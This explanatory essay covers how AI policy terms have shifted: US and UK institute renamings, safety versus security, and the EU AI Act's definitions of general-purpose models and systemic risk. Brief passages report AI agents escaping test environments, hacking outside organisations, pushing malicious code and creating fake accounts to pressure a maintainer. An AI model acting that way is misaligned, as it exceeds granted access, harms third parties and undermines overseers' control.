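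On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description of the old institute, because companies had worked with it voluntarily, as they would with the new centre. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the latter, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. These tasks include no mention of bias or of people losing control of AI.

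By late October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the federal government.

### How engineers separate the two words

In engineering, safety usually means protection from unintended harm, and security means protection from an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want AI researchers to keep to this distinction. They give the example of a message that noise or an attacker could alter in the same way, but that needs a different defence against each. Alice sends Bob some text over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation to find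 out whether noise has altered anything. The checksum is no use against Eve, who changes the text on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares only with Bob.

Under these definitions, an AI system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A medical system might resist every attempt to steal its records and still give worse diagnoses to some groups of patients, which would make it secure but unsafe.

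The distinction is useful for choosing tools, but many cases involve both safety and security. If someone hacks into a self-driving car and it crashes, the break-in is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure. Lin and colleagues use this example and treat it as one kind of failure leading to another, which seems right. So nobody can certify the car as safe without checking how easily a stranger could take control of it.

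A model that acts against its operator's wishes is harder to classify. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), in guidance issued with CAISSI and other agencies, calls such events "SI control incidents". For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) might get round restrictions on which networks it can reach, move sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't be, or exploit a software flaw to gain access. Judged by intent, this is a safety problem, because no person meant any harm. But network defenders have to detect and contain it, and they will use much the same methods as they would against a human intruder.

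The UK institute has "security" in its name but has investigated a failure of alignment, the original subject of AI safety. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with cyber safeguards turned off, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, and it published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. American officials have also found it easier to work with one category than two. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, covers attacks on AI systems together with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

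The terms are also confusing when applied to misuse, because someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent is an adversary of the public but may not be attacking the chatbot. Lin and colleagues note that Bengio's report counts preventing such misuse as safety and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's code. By those definitions, much of the AI Security Institute's work is safety work. Kyle was using "security" as in "national security", which means protecting the country rather than the model.

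### One Chinese word for both

Chinese has a single common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It appears in the ordinary phrases for food safety, traffic safety, national security and cybersecurity. A translator who used *anquan* in both the old and new names of the UK institute would produce the same Chinese name twice.

Translators working from Chinese into English must choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. In February 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published a technical document whose title Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. When China later turned the document into a national standard, the official English title used "security requirements" instead.

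The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (for example, by undermining national unity), discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. Providers have to screen their training data and test their models' answers for these risks. Most of the document is not about preventing accidents, as a reader might expect from the first title alone, or about keeping hackers out, as a reader might expect from the second.

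The document also tells providers to be careful with AI that might be able to deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological weapons. Translating the title with "safety" makes that passage look like a Chinese counterpart to Western worries about losing control of AI, while "security" makes it look more like part of the state's effort to protect itself. Either translation is acceptable, since the Chinese text doesn't separate the two ideas. Problems arise when a foreign official quotes the English title as evidence of what China has agreed to worry about. The list of risks is much better evidence, and a translator can help by printing *anquan* beside whichever English word they choose.

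### Separating the name from the government

Comparing an institute before and after its renaming doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because ministers and their policies may have changed too. The American institute was renamed in 2025, less than five months after Donald Trump took office, so the effect of the new name is very hard to separate from the effect of the new administration. Other moments in the two institutes' histories are more useful for judging what the name does.

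| Date | New name? | New leadership of the government? | What happened to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, July 2024 | No | Yes, Labour replaced the Conservatives | It carried on as the AI Safety Institute |
| UK, February 2025 | Yes | No | It dropped bias and gained a criminal misuse team |
| US, June 2025 | Yes | Yes, in January | It received a new list of tasks |
| US, autumn 2026 | Yes | No | Its list of tasks stayed almost the same |
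| UK, autumn 2026 | No | Yes, Andy Burnham had become prime minister | It was due to receive £120 million more |

The American renaming of 2026 comes closest to a change of name only. The institute's mission, as given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word Lutnick's list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". A privacy lawyer in Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that Trump's order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). By early December agencies were still using the term inconsistently (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). AI developers had mostly used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical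 intellect beyond human abilities, so the order applies a word for something far more capable to every chatbot a department buys. Two months is too short a time to tell whether that will affect what officials fear or fund.

The effect of the name is harder to isolate in the British case of February 2025. The government had not changed, but Kyle announced the name and the new priorities together, and he could have set up a criminal misuse team under the old name. The new name mainly served to inform the public and other departments of a decision he had made anyway.

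### What the institutes did afterwards

The UK's AI Security Institute studies more than its name suggests, and it still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". Its featured work in late 2026 included a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people, a topic closer to the institute's old interest in effects on society than to weapons or fraud. It also included a comparison of hacking ability, in which two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

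The American centre assessed the same two models, a striking overlap given that one body is named after security and the other after standards and innovation. The two have also continued to work together. NIST's list of publications includes a joint test of a model before its release, under the old names, and another joint exercise under the new ones. The list also includes a good deal of technical work that continued through the renaming, such as work on AI agents and on how to measure what models can do.

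In a clear change, the models that the list names as evaluated by CAISI alone are all Chinese: several from DeepSeek, then GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. That fits the instruction to assess "adversary" systems, which came from the new administration's policy and would have had the same effect whatever the institute was called. The international network that the US launched in San Francisco in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

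Scale AI and the institute announced a partnership in February 2025 that has outlasted both American renamings. In October 2026 it produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Each question asks for information with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesize a protein. Scale tested about 30 models. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous. Researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The government chose chemistry, which fits the 2025 task list, but an institute with "safety" in its name could have chosen it just as easily.

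The American centre still publishes some of its work, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says that it has stopped publishing its findings. The centre co-published the guidance on control incidents in October, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a model helps its users, followed on 24 November. Members of Congress had made a narrower complaint in August, that reports on how safely particular systems perform had suddenly stopped appearing. That is more plausible for American models than for Chinese ones, because there is an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out only in mid-August.

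Lutnick's list did not include AI acting outside its users' intentions, but sixteen months later his centre was advising companies on this in its guidance on control incidents. Events seem to have shaped this part of the agenda more than the centre's name or task list did.

### Did the new names narrow the work or protect it?

Critics saw both renamings as a narrowing. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* notes that "safety" had also covered misinformation and the effects of AI on society. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece about the American case, calls it a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". But MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes "the continuation of the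 Institute's core mission under a new name" and credits support from both parties.

Carvao is right about the priorities the Trump administration announced, and MacKenzie about much of the technical work. In Britain, the institute's scope did narrow on bias, but the persuasion study suggests that it didn't narrow much further, and calling the change a "pivot to cybersecurity" is an exaggeration.

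A stronger version of MacKenzie's view is that dropping "safety" kept the institutes alive. This is plausible for the American one. If Krueger is right that the administration associated AI safety with "wokeness", the old name was a liability, and closing a small office would have been easy. But we can't know what would have happened under the old name, and the institute still has little money or stability. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 it lost a director within days of hiring him, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports. The head of NIST has been filling in since.

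The British institute also gave up the word "safety", but it is in a far better position. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI taskforce on security. A month later the government pledged an extra £120 million, after what Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* calls "security incidents" involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The incidents are a simpler explanation for the money than the new name, though the word "security" may have made it easier to ask for.

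Demand for the American centre's kind of work has grown as well. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes an order Trump signed in June 2026 that seeks a month's access to advanced models before release. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill, also advanced by a House committee in June, that would write the centre into law and authorize its funding. The bill would protect the centre better than any choice of name, because a commerce secretary can rewrite its tasks as easily as its name.

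## "General-purpose AI": how the EU came to regulate models as well as uses

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", much as older EU laws sort medical devices. Software that ranked job applicants or judged creditworthiness would have to meet strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, while a spam filter would face almost none. The company selling the finished product would be responsible for it. If it had used another firm's model, the two firms would settle by contract how much the supplier had to disclose.

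A model without a specific purpose didn't fit this scheme. Every use on the high-risk list was specific, so a model sold for any use matched none of them, even though an intended purpose was whatever use the provider had in mind and could in principle be general. A small firm that built a hiring tool on such a model would carry all the duties for the tool, even though only the model's developer knew how it had trained the model.

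The Council, which represents the national governments, and the directly elected Parliament also had to agree on the final text. They proposed quite different definitions.

### From intended use to ability

In its first attempt, in November 2021, the Council proposed a clause under which putting a "general purpose AI system" on the market would not in itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who then put the system to a regulated use would legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. This would have benefited large developers by placing those duties on their customers.

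By December 2022, when the Council adopted its full negotiating position, the governments had largely changed their minds. They now defined a general purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". If customers might use such a system in a high-risk way, its provider would have duties much like those for high-risk systems. This helped customers, because their suppliers would share the work of complying. But a provider could avoid the duties by explicitly ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith. The definition also covered some rather narrow tools, since its examples included speech recognition and pattern detection.

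ChatGPT had come out days before the Council's vote, and by June 2023 Parliament was thinking mainly about products like it. Parliament moved the duties from systems to the models inside them, and borrowed the term "foundation model" from the Stanford researchers who had coined it. Parliament's definition required that a model be "designed for generality of output". Developers would have to assess risks, check their data, and document and register every such model, however it was used. Ruling out high-risk uses would no longer exempt them. Developers of models that generated content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on, a gain for authors and publishers.

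In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks came from how people used AI rather than from the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a collection of commentaries on legal definitions of AI, attribute the governments' resistance to a fear of holding back emerging European firms. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany stood to gain, but so did much larger American developers. The three governments failed to prevent binding duties, but they got part of what they wanted, since following a voluntary code of practice became one accepted way to show compliance.

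The negotiators reached a deal that December. Article 3(63) of the final Act defines a "general-purpose AI model", a term that takes "general-purpose" from the Council and "model" from Parliament. The definition differs from Parliament's in five places.

| Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 3(63) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "trained on broad data at scale" | "including where" developers train it on a large amount of data | The training method is now only an example, so a developer can't escape by inventing a new one |
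| "designed for generality of output" | "displays significant generality" | The developer's intentions no longer matter |
| "can be adapted to" many tasks | "capable of competently performing" them | Makers of models that need more training before they do anything well are better off |
| not in the definition | "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Downloads and online access count alike |
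| not in the definition | an exception for research, development and prototyping before release | Developers can experiment more freely |

The third change matters for models such as BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is a standard example of a foundation model. Users normally had to train BERT further for each task. It could be adapted to many tasks without being competent at many of them, so it fits Parliament's definition much better than the final one.

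Over two years, the test for general-purpose AI had moved from what a provider intended, to what a developer designed, to what a model can do. Outsiders can check only the last without access to the company's plans. The change was a clear improvement, because a definition based on intentions rewards companies for describing their products carefully.

### Which company should carry the duties

People who wanted duties on the original developers argued that developers know most about how they trained a model and what harm it might do. Lenhart and colleagues cite Boine and Rolnick's example of a schoolteacher who uses a language model to evaluate pupils. Evaluating pupils is a high-risk use, so the teacher or the school might count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to manage its risks and write technical documentation. Neither could do this well without the developer's help.

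Some flaws also originate in the model, where a customer can't repair them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI got the ban lifted by adding disclosures, but the data may have remained in the model.

The opposing argument was that harm depends on use, which deployers control. A developer can't foresee every sensitive setting in which its model might be used. If it had to train a separate model for each setting it did foresee, the models would no longer be general-purpose. A bank that builds a loan tool on a model can restrict the data the tool uses and have an employee review its decisions, but a developer that offers its model as a download may never learn that the bank is using it. Sun and colleagues also describe a Chinese case that fits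 this argument. A court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, rather than the underlying model, because components they had added had elicited the material.

Each argument is convincing for a different kind of duty. A developer's knowledge is a good reason to require disclosure, but not to make the developer manage risks in schools and banks it doesn't know about. The final Act mostly follows this division. Developers of general-purpose models have to document and disclose, while companies that build or deploy high-risk systems have to manage the risks of their particular use. Only developers of the most capable models, which fall in a stricter tier for "systemic risk", have wider duties to assess and reduce harm.

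### A number for generality

Article 3(63) sets no numerical threshold, so a company can't easily tell whether its model displays "significant generality". Recital 98, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should qualify, but it doesn't specify how much data that is.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, proposed in April 2025 to settle the matter with training compute, which combines parameters and data in a single number. Under the approach in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), it would presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if training had taken more than 10^22 operations. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the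 obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), followed in July and raised the figure tenfold. The criterion now has two parts:

- training took more than 10^23 operations, and
- the model can generate language (as text or speech), or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission gave language a special place because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It raised the figure because several of the small models that the lower figure was based on came from universities and non-profits, which had trained them purely for research. The change mainly helped small developers. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they are binding in practice because the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

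Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text from the internet. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this takes

6 × 10^10 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^23 operations,

which is nine times the threshold. The model generates text, and it has learned from text on all sorts of subjects, so it is very probably a general-purpose AI model.

Suppose another company uses slightly more computation, 10^24 operations, to train a model that only transcribes speech. This model also meets both parts of the criterion, because a transcript is text. But it can do only one thing, so the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. The Council had listed speech recognition as an example of general purpose AI in 2022, but two and a half years later the Commission used it as an example of what the term excludes.

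Conversely, a model below the threshold is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks well. In practice, companies can use the threshold to classify the easy cases and to see whether they will have to justify a classification.

The threshold doesn't fit Recital 98 very well. The Commission describes 10^23 operations as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of data. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations, which is more than Meta used for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Some small models are trained on that much text. The Commission's reference list includes a language model with 600 million parameters and 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which implies about 36 trillion tokens. But a billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens, which most people would call a large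 amount of data, takes only 3 × 10^22 operations and falls below the threshold.

A harder problem is how to count tasks. In its April draft, the AI Office suggested that a model trained only on computer code could fall outside the category, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The July guidelines count code as text and drop this example, but they don't explain how to classify such a model. Programming a game and analysing a company's accounts are the same task if judged by the model's output, which is code in both cases, but very different tasks if judged by what the user gets. Neither the definition nor the guidelines settle which way of counting is right.

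The word "competently" is similarly vague. Lenhart and colleagues point out that the guidelines don't explain how well a model has to perform, and that it is odd to assume only competent models are worth regulating, since incompetence is often the reason for regulating people.

### Testing abilities directly

The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. Burden and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2025, which Sun and colleagues summarize. It identifies general-purpose models by their abilities in four areas:

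- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

This is closer to the wording of Article 3(63), which is about what a model is "capable of". The transcription model would presumably do poorly in most of the four areas, so it would not need an exception. The test also avoids some of the trouble with counting tasks. A code-only model might do well at reasoning and badly at conversation, and a regulator could consider both results without first deciding whether coding is one task or many.

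But somebody has to choose the tests and the pass marks. The AI Office considered using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but decided in April 2025 that they were still too immature to classify models reliably. A developer also can't measure a model's abilities until after training, and it may have a reason not to test thoroughly, because a model that does badly would escape the duties. A compute figure is much harder to get wrong by accident, and a regulator can compare it with the chips and time a company used.

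The two methods would probably work best together, with compute as an easy first check and ability tests for disputed cases such as the code-only model. The guidelines allow for this, since the Commission may take benchmarks into account in future.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act allows that this may create a new model, with a new provider, but it doesn't specify when. The European Commission treats the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and the modification has to use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

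For the 10-billion-parameter model above, a third of the training compute is 3 × 10^23 operations. Because the model stays the same size, that also means a third of the data, or 5 trillion tokens. A hospital that trains the model on 100 million tokens of medical notes uses only 6 × 10^18 operations, about one fifty-thousandth of the limit.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier. In the example, this gives about 3.3 × 10^22, a ninth of the limit that would apply if the modifier knew the original compute, so it is worth asking the original developer for the figure.

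Modifiers who cross the threshold generally have to document only what they changed and the data they added. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, they take on that tier's duties for the modified model.

The rule currently applies to almost no one, as the Commission acknowledges by calling the criterion "primarily forward-looking". That is sensible for the hospital. But the amount of compute used in a modification is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Researchers have removed most of a model's trained refusals with a tiny fraction of the compute that the rule requires, so someone who did this and released the result would normally fall outside it. The general principle about significant change might still cover them, but a company relying on the compute limit would have no reason to expect that.

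### What model makers now owe

The new category let the EU place duties on companies that may never sell a finished product to the public. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

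The firm with the hiring tool now has a legal right to information that it would have had to bargain for under the 2021 proposal, and it can complain to the AI Office if the developer doesn't provide it. The copyright duties depart even further from that proposal. A developer copies books and pictures during training, before anyone uses the model, so a law that regulated only uses didn't cover this harm.

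Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. They still have the two copyright duties, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it.

The category also covers foreign developers. If a European company builds a product on an American model and sells it in the EU, the American developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the European company becomes the provider. This resembles the exclusion the Council wanted in 2022, except that it depends on where people use the model rather than what they use it for.

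The line between a model and a system is still uncertain. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model without first defining an AI model, and Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of systems but only 43 of models and related terms in the laws, standards and research they reviewed. They would count only the trained parameters and architecture as the model, so a customer who adds a search tool or a content filter would change the system but not the model. The schoolteacher's position hasn't improved much, because although the developer now has to supply information about the model, the school may still count as the provider of a high-risk system.

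### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, have a model recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than thirty providers received them, and that some requests concerned safety and others copyright and transparency. What a company has to answer at this stage depends directly on the definition of general-purpose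 AI, because the AI Office expects the company to have already checked whether its models are general-purpose.

Two incidents that summer raised questions about what the category covers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One reason for doubt is that the definition excludes models used for research or development before release. That exception protects harmless experiments, but it is poorly suited to models that can cause damage during testing.

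*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had nevertheless asked both companies by late November how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. Campaigners and some members of Parliament want the Commission to go further and use its powers to test models, impose fines and remove models from the market. It may not have enough staff to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

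The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends the Act. When the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone now supervises the system, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. There are exceptions for law enforcement, border management and several other uses. For a product like ChatGPT, it therefore matters less whether a fault lies in the model or in the software around it, because the same office will usually deal with both. The distinction still matters when one company builds on another's model.

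The omnibus also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Whether a system has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The European Union was worried that the old wording would classify too many systems as high-risk. The Act therefore still classifies systems by their intended purpose, although it classifies models by their capabilities.

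KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who described the Act in September 2026 as "fully enforced". That is fair for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but the omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Some organisations using them, for example, won't have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027. The rules for models, which were not in the 2021 proposal, have therefore taken effect before most of the rules for high-risk uses, its main subject.

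## "Systemic risk" in EU law: a term from finance given a new meaning

Economists use "systemic risk" to mean the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system will bring down the rest. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts" (quoted in Carey 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*).

Suppose Bank A collapses owing €10 billion to Bank B, and repays none of it. Bank B has only €6 billion of capital (what it owns minus what it owes), so it fails too, €4 billion short of what it owes. If Bank C is the lender B can't fully repay, and C has only €3 billion of capital, C also fails, although it never did business with A. An inspector who looked only at C's own borrowers would have had no reason to worry about A. A rule that stopped B from lending more than €5 billion to any one borrower would have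 prevented both later failures, because B could have absorbed the loss and repaid C.

EU legislators first used the concept of systemic risk in 2010, when they set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system. Other fields use it in much the same way. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds the most adaptable version in the mathematical study of dynamical systems, where a system is a set of interconnected parts and systemic risk is the risk of failures that cascade between them. The OECD applied the term to health, transport and telecommunications in 2003. Carey gives the example of air travel, which brings aid to a disaster quickly but also helped COVID-19 spread.

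### From banks to online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gave the term a looser meaning. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take steps to reduce them. Outside auditors check their work, and the Commission supervises it. The law doesn't define systemic risk, but it lists harms that platforms must consider, including harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health.

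Palumbo distinguishes two readings of the term. A risk might be systemic because it comes from a system, such as a very large platform, or because it threatens a system that society depends on, such as elections. He argues that if only the source mattered, the new category would be pointless, since any competent assessment of a platform would already consider how harm spreads through it. He concludes that the term covers both. On that reading, a false post that ruins one person's reputation would be an ordinary risk, while an algorithm that showed millions of voters the wrong polling date would be a systemic one.

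Neither reading requires a cascade of failures. A platform can damage an election without causing another platform to fail, and the law selects platforms by their size rather than their connections to one another.

### What Article 3(65) changed

The AI Act does define the term. Its definition, as the European Commission's *Article 3* gives it, has four parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
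- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model to the products built on it and the people who use them.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

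The condition about capabilities is the main difference from finance. None of the three banks was unusual in itself, and the danger came from the loans between them. Under the AI Act, a single model can pose a systemic risk because of what it can do. A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon would be a clear example, even if no other model or company failed as a result.

The value chain condition keeps some idea of spreading, but flaws spread only in one direction, from a model to the products built on it. Those products don't pass the flaw to one another, and tracing it back to the model doesn't require knowing how they are connected.

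Palumbo thinks the AI Act and the Digital Services Act mean nearly the same thing by "systemic risk", because "society as a whole" is broad enough to include almost any large harm. This seems right about the harms. But only the AI Act has a condition about capabilities, and that condition later had a large effect on which risks AI companies were told to look for.

### How a model enters the tier

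Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Suppose a company plans a model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the main training run takes

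6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just below the threshold. But the total also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model. If these take another 2 × 10^24 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks.

The company can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) describes this as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The company would have a reasonable case, since xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had already taken more than 10^26 operations, over nine times as many as the company's model. The company would still need test results,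 because a well-designed model can do a lot with little compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier, and the company has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

Now suppose the company skips the synthetic data and fine-tuning and stops at 9 × 10^24 operations. The presumption no longer applies, but the Commission can still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision:

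- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

A cheap, mediocre model could therefore join the tier if enough European firms built their customer service on it. Carey complains that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh these criteria against each other. The criteria also don't match the definition, since a company whose model is in the tier for its popularity would have to look for risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities that the model may not have.

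The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 3 × 10^25, the version of the model that took 1.1 × 10^25 would no longer be presumed to be in the tier, though the Commission could still designate it. In August 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

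### Whether the threshold works, and how many models it catches

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk". They recommend it only as an initial filter, a role it suits because companies can measure and forecast it early. They would base decisions about safety measures mainly on what a model can do. The Act comes fairly close to this approach, since a company can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

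Carey is much more critical, arguing that the threshold provides no certainty and no information about which risks the law is meant to prevent. He is right that it can misclassify models, since one below it might be dangerous if someone built it into critical infrastructure and one above it might be harmless. But his complaint about certainty goes too far, because developers can calculate training compute in advance. As a filter, the threshold also doesn't have to describe the risks, provided that another part of the law does.

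A more serious problem is that the Commission has to handle exceptions one at a time, which is practical only if there are few. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models raised this in July 2025, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be in the tier, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, creating a fast way to contest the presumption, or using measures other than compute.

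Carey puts the number of models, not providers, above the threshold in 2025 at around 25. That figure is too old to show how large the tier was in late 2026. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the tier. An up-to-date list would be better than any compute-based estimate, because it would reflect successful challenges and individual designations.

### The four risks that developers always assess

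Article 51 determines which companies have to manage systemic risks, but it doesn't tell them which risks to look for. The code of practice does. Although it is voluntary, it is the most detailed account of what the Commission accepts. Its final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

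- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model could make attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

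The list had been longer in earlier drafts.

| Version | Main list of risks | Place of discrimination |
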